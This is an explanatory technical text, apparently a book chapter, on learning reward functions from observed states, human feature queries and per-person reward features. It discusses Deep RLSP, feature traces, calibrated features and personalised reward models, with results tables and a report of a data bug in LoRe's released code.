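The networks have to stay consistent with one another, so as the reward changes, the algorithm retrains the forward policy and then trains the inverse policy on the forward policy's behaviour. It starts with one-step histories and gradually lengthens them to ten steps, since short histories are easier to match. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual increase crucial.

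Deep RLSP also loses some information about where Alice began. If a robot sees her leaving the airport in San Francisco, it should infer a different flight depending on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. The inverse models in Deep RLSP can't make this distinction because they train on a mixture of trajectories with no fixed starting point. In principle, the algorithm could infer a past in which nothing happened, where the earliest state equals the observed one and Alice's policy is to do nothing. The researchers did not see this in their experiments, and giving more weight to histories that began near a plausible starting state made little overall difference.

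### Features from unlabelled experience

Deep RLSP keeps the reward linear but learns the features through self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on targets taken from the data instead of human labels. Training the features on the reward gradient would probably have produced a degenerate reward, because only a single state was available.

Their network was a variational autoencoder, trained on data from 100 runs in which a simulated robot moved at random. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, with some random noise, and a decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a second term, which keeps the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. It uses every state in the data, whether or not Alice would like that state.

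After training, the encoder describes each state with 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The observed state has to determine only 30 weights, instead of the encoder's many parameters.

This way of learning features uses no information about what people care about. In the grid worlds from 2019, for example, nothing in the data marks the purple door as more important than any other square, so training would not push an autoencoder to give it a feature. Lindner and colleagues therefore used the original hand-written features in these environments, and Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP in all of them.

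### Results from one state

For the main tests, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward of a simulated robot and gave Deep RLSP one state from the expert's behaviour. They used three robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: a cheetah that runs on two legs, a hopper that jumps on one, and an inverted pendulum, which is a pole that the agent has to keep upright. Each state includes the joints' speeds as well as their positions, so it gives some information about how the robot was moving.

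Two other methods provide a comparison. One ignores the past and rewards a state for resembling the observed one:

$$r(s) = \frac{\phi(s_0) \cdot \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two lists of features, and the denominator is the length of the first list. The other method, GAIL, imitates the expert and received a little more information, because each state came with an action and the next state. The table shows the average true return over three runs, with the standard error in brackets.

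| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similarity to observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall costs a penalty | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

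The cheetah learned from one state to run in the right direction, and earned about 35 percent of the expert's return running forwards and 43 percent running backwards. Teaching it to run forwards from human preferences takes 750 comparisons, according to Lindner and colleagues. However, the state in their experiment came from a policy trained on the true reward, and a person's living room is unlikely to show what that person wants as clearly.

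The pendulum result is weaker than its average suggests. The standard error is close to the average, which is possible with three runs and no negative returns only if one run earned nearly all of the return. That run must have kept the pole up for most of the episode, while the other two failed almost completely. Deep RLSP was also given data from an expert that could balance the pole. The researchers added it because the pole falls over at once under random actions, so the random data contained hardly any examples of it balanced.

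The two hopper rows come from the same policies. Deep RLSP's hopper jumped but often fell, which ended the episode early. GAIL's hopper stood still or fell slowly, so it collected more reward under the original rules.

Additional states made Deep RLSP more reliable on the cheetah. With ten states, it averaged 6,917 forwards (standard error 421). It averaged 7,917 backwards, still far below the 12,829 that the similarity method reached with ten states.

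### How much of the work do the features do?

Given a single state, the simple similarity reward scored higher than Deep RLSP on both cheetah tasks. The difference was within the margin of error for running forwards, but the similarity reward was clearly better for running backwards, with 93 percent of the expert's return. This method uses only the observed state and the features, without simulating the past or modelling what Alice would have done.

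Lindner and colleagues concluded that a single state specifies the running task very well, even without information about the dynamics beyond what the features contain. The form of the reward may explain part of this. A linear reward keeps rising in the direction of the observed features. If some features track speed, a cheetah that runs faster than the observed one earns even more, as it would under the true reward for running. Balancing a pole is different because the best angle lies between two bad ones. A linear reward can express this only if a feature, or a combination of features, has its highest or lowest value near the upright position. This explanation would fit the similarity method's return of 6 on the pendulum, but nobody tested it.

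Much of the features' usefulness may also come from the simulator. The autoencoder described each state with 30 numbers, more than the simulator itself used, so it didn't have to discard anything. It could have produced something close to a reordered list of joint positions and speeds, which the simulator's designers had chosen as a good description of a moving robot. The reported comparisons don't include a reward on the raw joint values, so they don't show how much the autoencoder added. A camera image of Alice's room provides no such description, and an autoencoder trained on images might barely encode a crack in the vase, because the crack changes so few pixels.

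Simulating the past helps in other cases. In the grid worlds, the similarity method failed with the toy train and wrongly inferred that the robot should save its batteries. With the apples, it also rewarded the robot for staying near its original location, so the robot avoided the farthest tree. Deep RLSP made none of these mistakes, because it simulated how the state had come about.

How similarity is measured also matters. With several observed states, the researchers tried rewarding a robot for resembling the closest one. On the cheetah, this gave slightly negative returns in both directions, while averaging the features of the same states worked well. An average keeps what the states have in common, such as speed, whereas a robot may be able to satisfy the closest-state reward with one particular pose.

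### Balancing and jumping

Running has an obvious reward, so the researchers also tried behaviours that are hard to describe in a formula. They used DADS, an algorithm that finds distinct behaviours without any reward, and kept the two cheetah skills that weren't a form of running. The cheetah balanced on its front leg while moving slowly forward in one, and made big leaps in the other.

Deep RLSP learned from a single state to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. GAIL's cheetah balanced on its front leg and head but hardly moved forward. None of the similarity methods produced anything like either skill. This is the paper's best evidence that simulating the past can add information the features alone don't supply.

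Learning to jump took more states than learning to balance. With one state, the cheetah hopped erratically, and with ten its jumps were slightly bigger. With 50, it matched the original jump fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues suspect that a mid-air state with high speeds is consistent with too many kinds of jump. The balancing state had low joint speeds, which made it unlikely that the cheetah was passing through that pose during a flip.

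The researchers made these comparisons by watching videos themselves. They tried to measure similarity by training a classifier to tell the learned behaviour from the original, but it didn't separate the methods clearly, even where the videos looked completely different.

The policies in the videos had also trained only briefly on each version of the reward. When the researchers optimised the final reward for longer, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips, and the jumping became very erratic. The learned reward could therefore guide a weak optimiser but not a stronger one. In early tests, training the policy more during reward learning reduced this problem, but a full evaluation would have taken too much computing time.

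### Ten steps into the past

Deep RLSP can simulate the past only for as long as its inverse models remain accurate. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. The simulated histories looked reasonable up to ten steps and became much worse between ten and thirty. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the short history caused the unstable balancing, since nothing in it would reward staying up for longer. If a vase has stood in a room for years, ten steps would cover almost none of the time in which Alice might have broken it.

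The inverse models were hard to train. The inverse dynamics model and the features also depended on data from random behaviour, which may never reach the states that matter. The pendulum was the extreme case of this problem. A robot acting at random in a kitchen would be unlikely to bake bread, so the data for both would have no examples of a loaf coming out of the oven.

The method also relied on an accurate simulator to predict forward in time. When the researchers replaced it with a learned model, the reward and policy worked inside that model but not in the real environment. They expected better learned models to help, but acknowledged that their simple way of learning features was unlikely to work for real robots. The "person" and the robot also had the same body in their experiments, so the robot could use the inferred policy directly. A household robot would have to separate what Alice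 wants from how a human body achieves it.

Shah himself guessed in 2019 that recording many people's behaviour and applying IRL would work considerably better than inferring preferences from states, because it would provide far more data. He also expected inference from states to be more fragile, since a small error in the dynamics, features or list of possible actions could badly distort the inferred reward. He argued for using states because they are easy to obtain and contain information about what not to do, which people rarely think to mention.

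### Later work on arranged rooms

Shah wrote his PhD dissertation, "Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World", on this idea. *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the dissertation's argument that an AI system should be able to infer some human preferences from the current state, because people have shaped that state to suit themselves. The idea has a counterpart in psychology, in studies of the social inferences that people draw from physical evidence. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites Deep RLSP alongside such studies.

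More recent work in robotics applies similar evidence to the narrower question of where a particular person would put an object. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) combines earlier observations of a user arranging objects with the objects already in place when the robot starts. If the mugs are on the lower shelf, that can help the robot choose where to put the bowls. The robot relies on these observations instead of asking the user, but it can use more than one state.

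*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) objects that such systems capture a person's preferences in learned representations that don't reveal the factors behind them. It instead describes arrangements using criteria that people can interpret, and reports that the results match human preferences when the weights on those criteria come from the participants.

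## Asking people which features matter

In the methods so far, the features usually came from a designer or a simulator, and people gave evidence only about the reward. Robotics researchers have also asked people about the features themselves. The extra questions take time, but with the right features, a robot only has to learn a few weights from demonstrations or comparisons. It can also reuse those features to learn later rewards.

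### Teaching a missing feature

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm aside. If the robot has features for the cup's angle and its height above the table but none for the laptop, it can't explain the push by changing the weights on its features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot then asks about the missing feature instead of asking for demonstrations of the whole task.

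The robot detects the problem by estimating β, the reliability coefficient in the Boltzmann formula. The estimate is high if the robot's features explain the push and low if the push looks random in terms of those features. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person starts with the arm right above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

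A small neural network then learns to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than the states after it, so the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula with the feature's value in place of the reward. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. Additional pairs, labelled as ties, encourage all traces to start at one common value and end at another.

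The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the original push. Suppose the feature adds up to 3 along the planned path and 1 along the corrected path. With a step size of 0.5, the penalty for being near the laptop rises from 0 to 1. A single push can set this weight because the robot attributes the push to only the feature that changed most.

With ten traces per feature, the networks closely matched most of the six features that an expert taught them, across 10,000 test states that included many far from any trace. They learned only the rough shape of a more complex feature, which penalised passing between two objects. Bobu and colleagues also compared the method with maximum-entropy IRL, which used a neural network with access to the known features and up to ten demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature, the rewards built from traces were closer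 to the true reward at every amount of data. IRL did not improve steadily as the number of demonstrations grew.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations. However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers had also restricted each network's input to either the arm's positions or its orientations, because misleading correlations made training on both together work poorly.

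A trace shows where a feature is high or low, but not whether the person wants it to be high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feature traces as purely supplementary because other evidence has to determine the reward. Demonstrations can also provide that evidence. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), an extended version of this work, a person can first teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the whole task.

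### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't give a trace unless they know what the missing feature is. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, asked a question that doesn't require this. The person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. A neural network φ maps each trajectory to a short list of numbers, and training brings the chosen two closer to each other than to the third:

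$$L = \max\left(\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(B)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(A)-\phi(C)\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\right)$$

A and B are the chosen pair, C is the odd one out, and α is the margin by which the second squared distance should exceed the first. The full loss adds the same expression with A and B swapped.

An answer of this kind could correct the mistake in the six-state example, where one observation of an intact vase on the right made "broken, right" score higher than "intact, left". Suppose Alice considers "intact, right", "intact, left" and "broken, right", and picks the two intact vases. With the original four features, the squared distance from "intact, right" is 2 to "intact, left" but only 1 to "broken, right", so the loss with a margin of 1 is 2. If the feature "intact" takes the value 2 instead of 1, the squared distance to "broken, right" rises to 4 and the loss falls to 0. One gradient step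 on the original observation then ranks every intact vase above every broken one, with a reward of 5/3 for "intact, left" and 2/3 for "broken, right".

Someone who likes broken vases and someone who doesn't could agree about which behaviours are similar, so researchers can pool similarity answers from people with different preferences. Bobu and colleagues first tried this with simulated people and a simulated arm. Each trajectory was described by 2,037 numbers, and the simulated people judged similarity by four features, such as the distance to the table. A hundred similarity queries were too few to help. With 1,000, the learned features led to more accurate rewards than features from an autoencoder or from networks trained on the same number of preference comparisons. Training on preference comparisons first was often worse than starting from random features, perhaps because the networks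 learned features that merely correlated with the training preferences.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity queries about an arm moving near a table and a laptop. The researchers trained one network on all 1,000 answers and fitted a reward for each person to 70 of that person's comparisons. The learned features predicted the true ones about twice as well as random features did. They also worked almost equally well for a person whose similarity answers the network had not seen. But reward accuracy improved much less than in simulation, and 70 comparisons is still a lot to ask of each new person.

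Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other when both changed. Their answers can also depend on their preferences. A person who cares mainly about the laptop may call two trajectories alike because both avoid it, even if one is much higher above the table.

### Features that matter only in some contexts

A correct feature may matter only some of the time. Distance from a stove is important when the stove is hot and irrelevant when it is off. A fixed weight on this distance can't express that. Learning a new reward for each stove setting could, but the person would have to express the same general preferences again each time. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, proposed calibrated features, which let the context change the feature while the weights stay the same:

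$$r(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here φ_i is the original feature, such as the distance from the stove. The calibrated feature φ′_i is a small neural network that takes φ_i and the complete state and returns an adjusted value. The weight θ_i measures how much the person cares about the feature compared with the others. Since the network receives the complete state, nobody has to specify in advance that the stove's heat is the relevant context.

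For example, suppose a robot can carry a plate directly over the stove or take a detour past a laptop. On a scale from 0 to 1, the direct route is 0.1 from the stove and 0.8 from the laptop, while the detour is 0.9 from the stove and 0.3 from the laptop. If both weights are 1, the detour scores higher on the original features, by 1.2 to 0.9, whether the stove is hot or off. When the stove is off, the calibrated stove distance should be the same on both routes. If that distance is 1, the direct route scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.3. When the stove is hot, if the calibrated stove distance is 0 on the direct route and 0.8 on the detour, the detour scores higher, by 1.1 to 0.8.

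People train a calibrated feature by answering contextual feature queries. They see two states and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature given the context, or that the two are equal. They don't say which state they prefer overall. For example, someone who doesn't mind how close the robot is to the stove when it's off will answer "equal" if the stove is off in both states, which teaches the network to ignore the distance in that context.

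The likelihood is again the Bradley–Terry formula, with the calibrated feature in place of the reward. An answer of "equal" has a target probability of 1/2, so its loss is smallest when the two values are the same. The researchers gave "equal" answers ten times the weight of the others. After this training they froze the calibrated features, so they only had to learn one weight per feature from ordinary comparisons.

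Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features. The context was the stove's heat and the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. They did not train a separate reward for each context. They compared their method with multi-task learning, in which one network learns shared features and the effects of context together, from comparisons made under several training rewards. They tried versions with 10, 25 and 50 training rewards, and one with a single reward.

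Each method received 100 preliminary queries when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. It then learned ten new rewards from a few comparisons each. The table shows how often the learned rewards predicted new comparisons correctly. The multi-task results are from the best version in each case.

| Object | Features that context affects | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Multi-task, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Multi-task, 10 comparisons |
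|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Calibrated features led by 4 to 15 percentage points in all twelve combinations of object and affected features. The researchers also report matching the accuracy of multi-task learning while using a tenth as many comparisons, not counting the preliminary queries.

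The tests suited the method because the simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the model assumes. When context affected only one feature, the researchers also specified which one for the method and left the other two unchanged. The method's lead was generally smaller when context affected all three features and it had to learn each of them.

The learned features also failed when the stove was off, which is the case that motivates the method. The stove's heat took random values between 0 and 1, so the training data contained hardly any states with the stove completely off, and the network didn't learn that distance is irrelevant in those states. This failure did not appear in a later study with people, which used a few fixed heat settings.

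In that study, 12 people answered 100 queries about the distance between a utensil and a person, and 100 about the distance from the stove. They rated how well each version of a feature captured what they wanted, on a combined scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 for the original features to 19.4 with 25 queries and 22.3 with 50, but only to 22.7 with 100. The study did not learn rewards from the participants' own comparisons, so the accuracy figures in the table come from simulated people.

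The participants also differed in how they thought context should matter. Half wanted sharper utensils to stay farther from the person. Others described a zone that no utensil should enter, or a distance beyond which they didn't care. One participant wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. A calibrated feature that one person taught may therefore need changes for another.

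### Asking why an example is better

Researchers can also ask about features alongside ordinary comparisons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two mushrooms, say which had the better colour, shape and so on, and describe which features had mattered.

In the model, the total reward is the sum of a separate reward for each feature. The Bradley–Terry formula can therefore be applied to two mushrooms' rewards for a single feature, such as colour, as well as to their total rewards. Training minimises a weighted average of two losses, one from answers about single features and one from the usual comparisons of whole options, and equal weights worked best.

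The word "pragmatic" refers to what people imply by leaving something out. If somebody doesn't mention a feature, the algorithm treats it as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of one or more unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the original preference. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 additional comparisons.

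This can resolve an ambiguity in the vase example. When Alice preferred "intact, right" to "broken, left", the model weighted the location as heavily as the vase's condition. If she says that only the condition mattered, the algorithm also trains on "intact, left" over "broken, right". The changes to the location weights cancel, and a step on the average of the two comparisons leaves a weight of 1/2 on "intact" and 0 on every location. But if she did care about the location and forgot to mention it, the invented comparison may have the wrong label.

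Peng and colleagues tested this on mushrooms with six features, using simulated answers. Their learning curves show that the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, though the paper gives no single figure for the reduction. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also needed fewer comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

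In a study with 36 people, one group of 12 only compared mushrooms, a second also judged every feature, and a third used the full method. Each person answered 30 queries. The rewards learned from the third group's answers were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. However, the researchers gave participants reward functions to follow, so participants didn't have to figure out what they wanted.

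The second group took significantly longer than the group that only compared mushrooms. The third group showed no significant increase in time or frustration. This is surprising because, according to the study, the third group's queries included both the feature judgements and a description. With 12 people in each group, chance differences between participants could explain part of the result, and the study could have missed a moderate increase in effort.

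### What the questions cost

| Method | What the person does | Amount in the user study |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from high to low values of a feature | 10 traces per feature |
| Similarity queries | Picks the two most similar of three trajectories | 100 queries per person, pooled across ten people |
| Contextual feature queries | Picks the state that better respects one feature | 100 queries per feature |
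| Pragmatic feature preferences | Picks an option, judges its features and describes what mattered | 30 queries per person, across six rewards |

These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks were different and one trace takes more work than one click. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told participants to expect 8 to 10 minutes for 100 contextual feature queries, or about 5 to 6 seconds each. That is slightly longer than most people took to compare two video clips in the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues.

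The effort saved by asking about features depends on how many rewards use them. Suppose 100 questions about a feature reduce the comparisons needed for each reward that uses it from 100 to 10. The person then answers 110 questions instead of 100 for one reward, but 120 instead of 200 for two.

### When people can't name or show a feature

Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that a person may know it is missing but not how to teach it. Moving an arm from a comfortable position to an uncomfortable one may change its speed, height and distance from the person all at once. A calibrated feature doesn't help, because it needs an original feature that people can interpret. Pragmatic feature preferences also need a list of features, and some preferences may not break down into separate features. Peng and colleagues mention a person who prefers a football to a basketball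 without caring separately about size, colour or bounce.

Similarity queries let people answer without naming any features. But the resulting features are unlabelled numbers, so a person can't easily check whether they include comfort, for example, or correct them if they don't.

Other people can name a feature but struggle to demonstrate it. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time, even though the distance matters to them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, modelled this by giving each feature its own β:

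$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

The weight θ_i measures how much the person cares about feature i, and β_i measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. Only their product affects the behaviour, so the demonstrations are the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation is normal. It tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than random queries did. Checking for variation requires several demonstrations, since a single one shows none.

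Asking for another demonstration burdens someone who has already struggled to give one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead asked people to make comparisons about the unclear features, and told them what to pay attention to in each one. In simulations with few queries, targeting these features improved results by up to 30.8 percent over a standard way of choosing comparisons. In a study with people, both the targeting and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward.

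When people can say which feature is missing, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes using their spoken or written corrections to change the list of features and their demonstrations to set the weights. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" identifies a feature, and a demonstration can show how much longer a path the person will accept to avoid it.

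## Sharing reward features across people and tasks

Asking someone about features takes up their time, but developers of language models already collect other people's comparisons in large numbers. They can use these comparisons to learn a feature function, freeze it, and fit only a few weights to each new person. The feature function can be a large neural network, so the reward can depend on an answer in complicated ways, while the new person's observations only have to determine the weights.

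### Meta-learned IRL

An earlier version of this idea shared knowledge between tasks instead of people. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a model can learn a new one quickly, to set the starting parameters of a reward model. Each round of training samples several tasks and, for each one, takes a few gradient steps from the starting parameters on a few demonstrations. It then adjusts the starting parameters to make other demonstrations of the same task more probable under the resulting reward.

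Good starting weights can correct the mistake in the six-state example, where "broken, right" scored 2/3 and "intact, left" only 1/6 after one observation. Suppose demonstrations from other households had moved the starting weight on "intact" from 0 to 1. After the same gradient step, "intact, left" scores about 0.94, while "broken, right" stays at 2/3.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) instead makes the reward depend on a hidden variable that represents the task, such as the position of the goal. The same network gives the reward for a different task when the variable's value changes. The method learns from a mix of demonstrations from many tasks, without task labels, and doesn't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that such methods combine IRL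 with a second objective that makes the hidden variable informative about the behaviour.

Both methods learn from other tasks how a new observation should generalise, so a designer doesn't have to decide it. But in the 2018 method, a new demonstration can still change every parameter of the reward model. If the model is expressive enough, too many gradient steps on that demonstration could produce a degenerate reward. Freezing the features prevents most of these changes to the model.

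### One feature function, many sets of weights

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 percent prefer the other. A model that can't tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49 percent of them every time, or it can alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for a reward that depends on the person:

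$$r_h(x, y) = \phi(x, y) \cdot w_h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ is a shared feature function with d outputs. Each person h has their own weights w_h. In the main experiments, φ was a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model whose final layer was replaced with one output for each feature. There were usually 32 features, so a new person had 32 weights.

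Training uses ordinary comparisons, each labelled with its rater's anonymous number, and raters don't have to explain their preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the likelihood of each comparison, using that rater's own reward. Gradient descent adjusts φ using everyone's comparisons and each rater's weights using only that rater's.

Identifying each rater by number matters because disagreements can cancel out. If half the raters like long answers and the other half like short ones, making a single reward for everybody depend on length doesn't improve its fit. With rater numbers, a model can fit both groups using one length feature, with a positive weight for the first group and a negative weight for the second.

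The developers adapt the model to a new person by freezing φ and fitting only w_h. This is logistic regression on known numbers, which is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Training φ and the weights together is harder because the model multiplies two unknowns. If the feature differs by 2 between two answers and its weight is 3, the difference in reward is 6. It is also 6 if the numbers are -2 and -3. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0 and the model gives the two answers the same reward. This fits the data worse than either solution does, so the joint problem isn't convex.

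Although the problem is convex, a few comparisons don't determine the weights. Many different sets of 32 weights can usually fit ten comparisons perfectly. Which set the algorithm finds depends on where it starts, when it stops and whether it penalises large weights.

How a new person's comparison generalises also depends on the features, because the similarity between answers is now the dot product of features learned from earlier raters. The earlier raters' data only partly determines this generalisation, because doubling a feature and halving every rater's weight on it leaves all their rewards unchanged but gives that feature more influence when a new person's weights are fitted by gradient steps.

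### More raters or more examples?

Barreto and colleagues also proved how far a model's average loss on its training comparisons can be from its average loss over the whole population. Suppose m randomly drawn raters each make n comparisons, and the loss on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. For any one model chosen before seeing the data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|L_{\text{population}} - L_{\text{training}}| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

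V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. V_between measures how much people's average losses differ. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the effect of V_within, so with a fixed group of raters the bound can't fall below a certain level, however many comparisons each of them makes. Adding raters reduces both effects, and the bound falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√m.

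For example, let δ be 0.05, V_within 0.04 and V_between 0.01. The first three rows of the table show different ways to divide the same budget of 1,000 comparisons.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Bound on the difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater makes only one. In this example, a thousand people answering one question each give a better guarantee than a hundred people answering unlimited questions.

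A second bound covers models fitted to the data, and it also depends on the capacity of the model class. Barreto and colleagues measure capacity as N, the smallest number of representative models needed for every model in the class to have nearly the same loss as one of them in every case. The term g becomes ln(2N/δ), so the bound depends on capacity only through its logarithm, as in the simpler bounds for error-free labels. With a million representative models, g would rise from about 3.7 to 17.5. The fitted model's loss exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most about twice the new bound.

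This supports giving the feature function a large network, but the advice about one comparison per rater should be treated with caution. If each rater has separate weights, those weights can fit a single comparison perfectly using almost any features that differ between the two answers. The comparison then provides little information about which features people share. A small difference between training loss and true loss does not help if both are high. Barreto and colleagues offer the result as a guide to allocating resources, and in their experiments each of 60 artificial raters labelled roughly 3,200 comparisons.

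Too many features cause a related problem. With 60 raters and 60 features, the network could make each feature the complete reward of one rater and give that rater a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the other features. This would amount to 60 separate reward models, and training wouldn't require the network to learn what the raters have in common. Barreto and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of features and the size of the network, or penalising complexity. The limit didn't have to be strict in their tests. A model with 128 features, trained on only 60 raters, still improved as new people gave more comparisons.

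### How many comparisons a new person needs

For their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons of answers from language models. They replaced its labels with the choices of simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, including its length, the proportion of adverbs and the share of words that were synonyms of words in the prompt. They did not give the reward-feature model these properties, so it had to learn its own features from the choices. They then adapted the model to 500 people who were not part of the training.

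| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, which gives everybody the same reward, scored 62.6 percent, so the personalised reward was worse for someone who had made five comparisons or fewer. Barreto and colleagues point out that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit so few choices. With ten comparisons, the personalised reward was clearly better. The score for 30 comparisons is less certain than the others, with a 99 percent confidence interval of about 8 points either way.

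The researchers also tested whether training needed numbers identifying the raters. They froze all but the last layer of the ordinary reward model and fitted that layer to each new person's ten comparisons. Accuracy was 62.9 percent, about the same as without adaptation. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters fail to capture how people differ. The comparison isn't quite even, because this version fitted 1,024 weights per person instead of 32.

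A method that adapted a small non-linear network along with the weights scored at most 55 percent with ten comparisons and at most 57 percent with a hundred. Two language models from 2024 performed at about chance on these unusual preferences when given ten of the person's choices in the prompt.

Barreto and colleagues then used the learned rewards to choose among up to 40 answers to each prompt. After 30 comparisons, the artificial people preferred the personalised choice more often than the ordinary reward model's choice, and this advantage grew with the number of answers.

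Simulated people with random likes and dislikes disagree more neatly than real people do. A more realistic test replaced them with existing reward models that developers had trained on real human preferences, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The researchers trained on the preferences of all but one of these models, then adapted to the remaining one using 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. But the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which favours a method that can represent disagreement.

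### LoRe and PReF

Two other groups proposed almost the same architecture in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pretrained reward model and freezes its internal representation of each answer, a list of 4,096 numbers. It learns a linear map from this list to a small number of basis rewards, which serve as the shared features. Each person's weights on the basis rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1.

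They divided people into a seen group, whose comparisons trained the basis, and an unseen group, whose comparisons only set their own weights. The table gives the published accuracies. Each artificial person in the first row had preferences close to those of one of ten existing reward models. The second row uses real workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the third uses PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries.

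| Data | Comparisons per unseen person | One reward for everybody, unseen people | LoRe, seen people | LoRe, unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial people | 9 | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A bug in LoRe's released code casts doubt on the PRISM result, in which four comparisons apparently work as well for a new person as for someone in the training data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the right answer by its punctuation. When they fixed this, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model.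 They report that the LoRe researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published accuracies. The published figures on PRISM are well below 98 percent, so it is hard to say how much of each one came from the bug.

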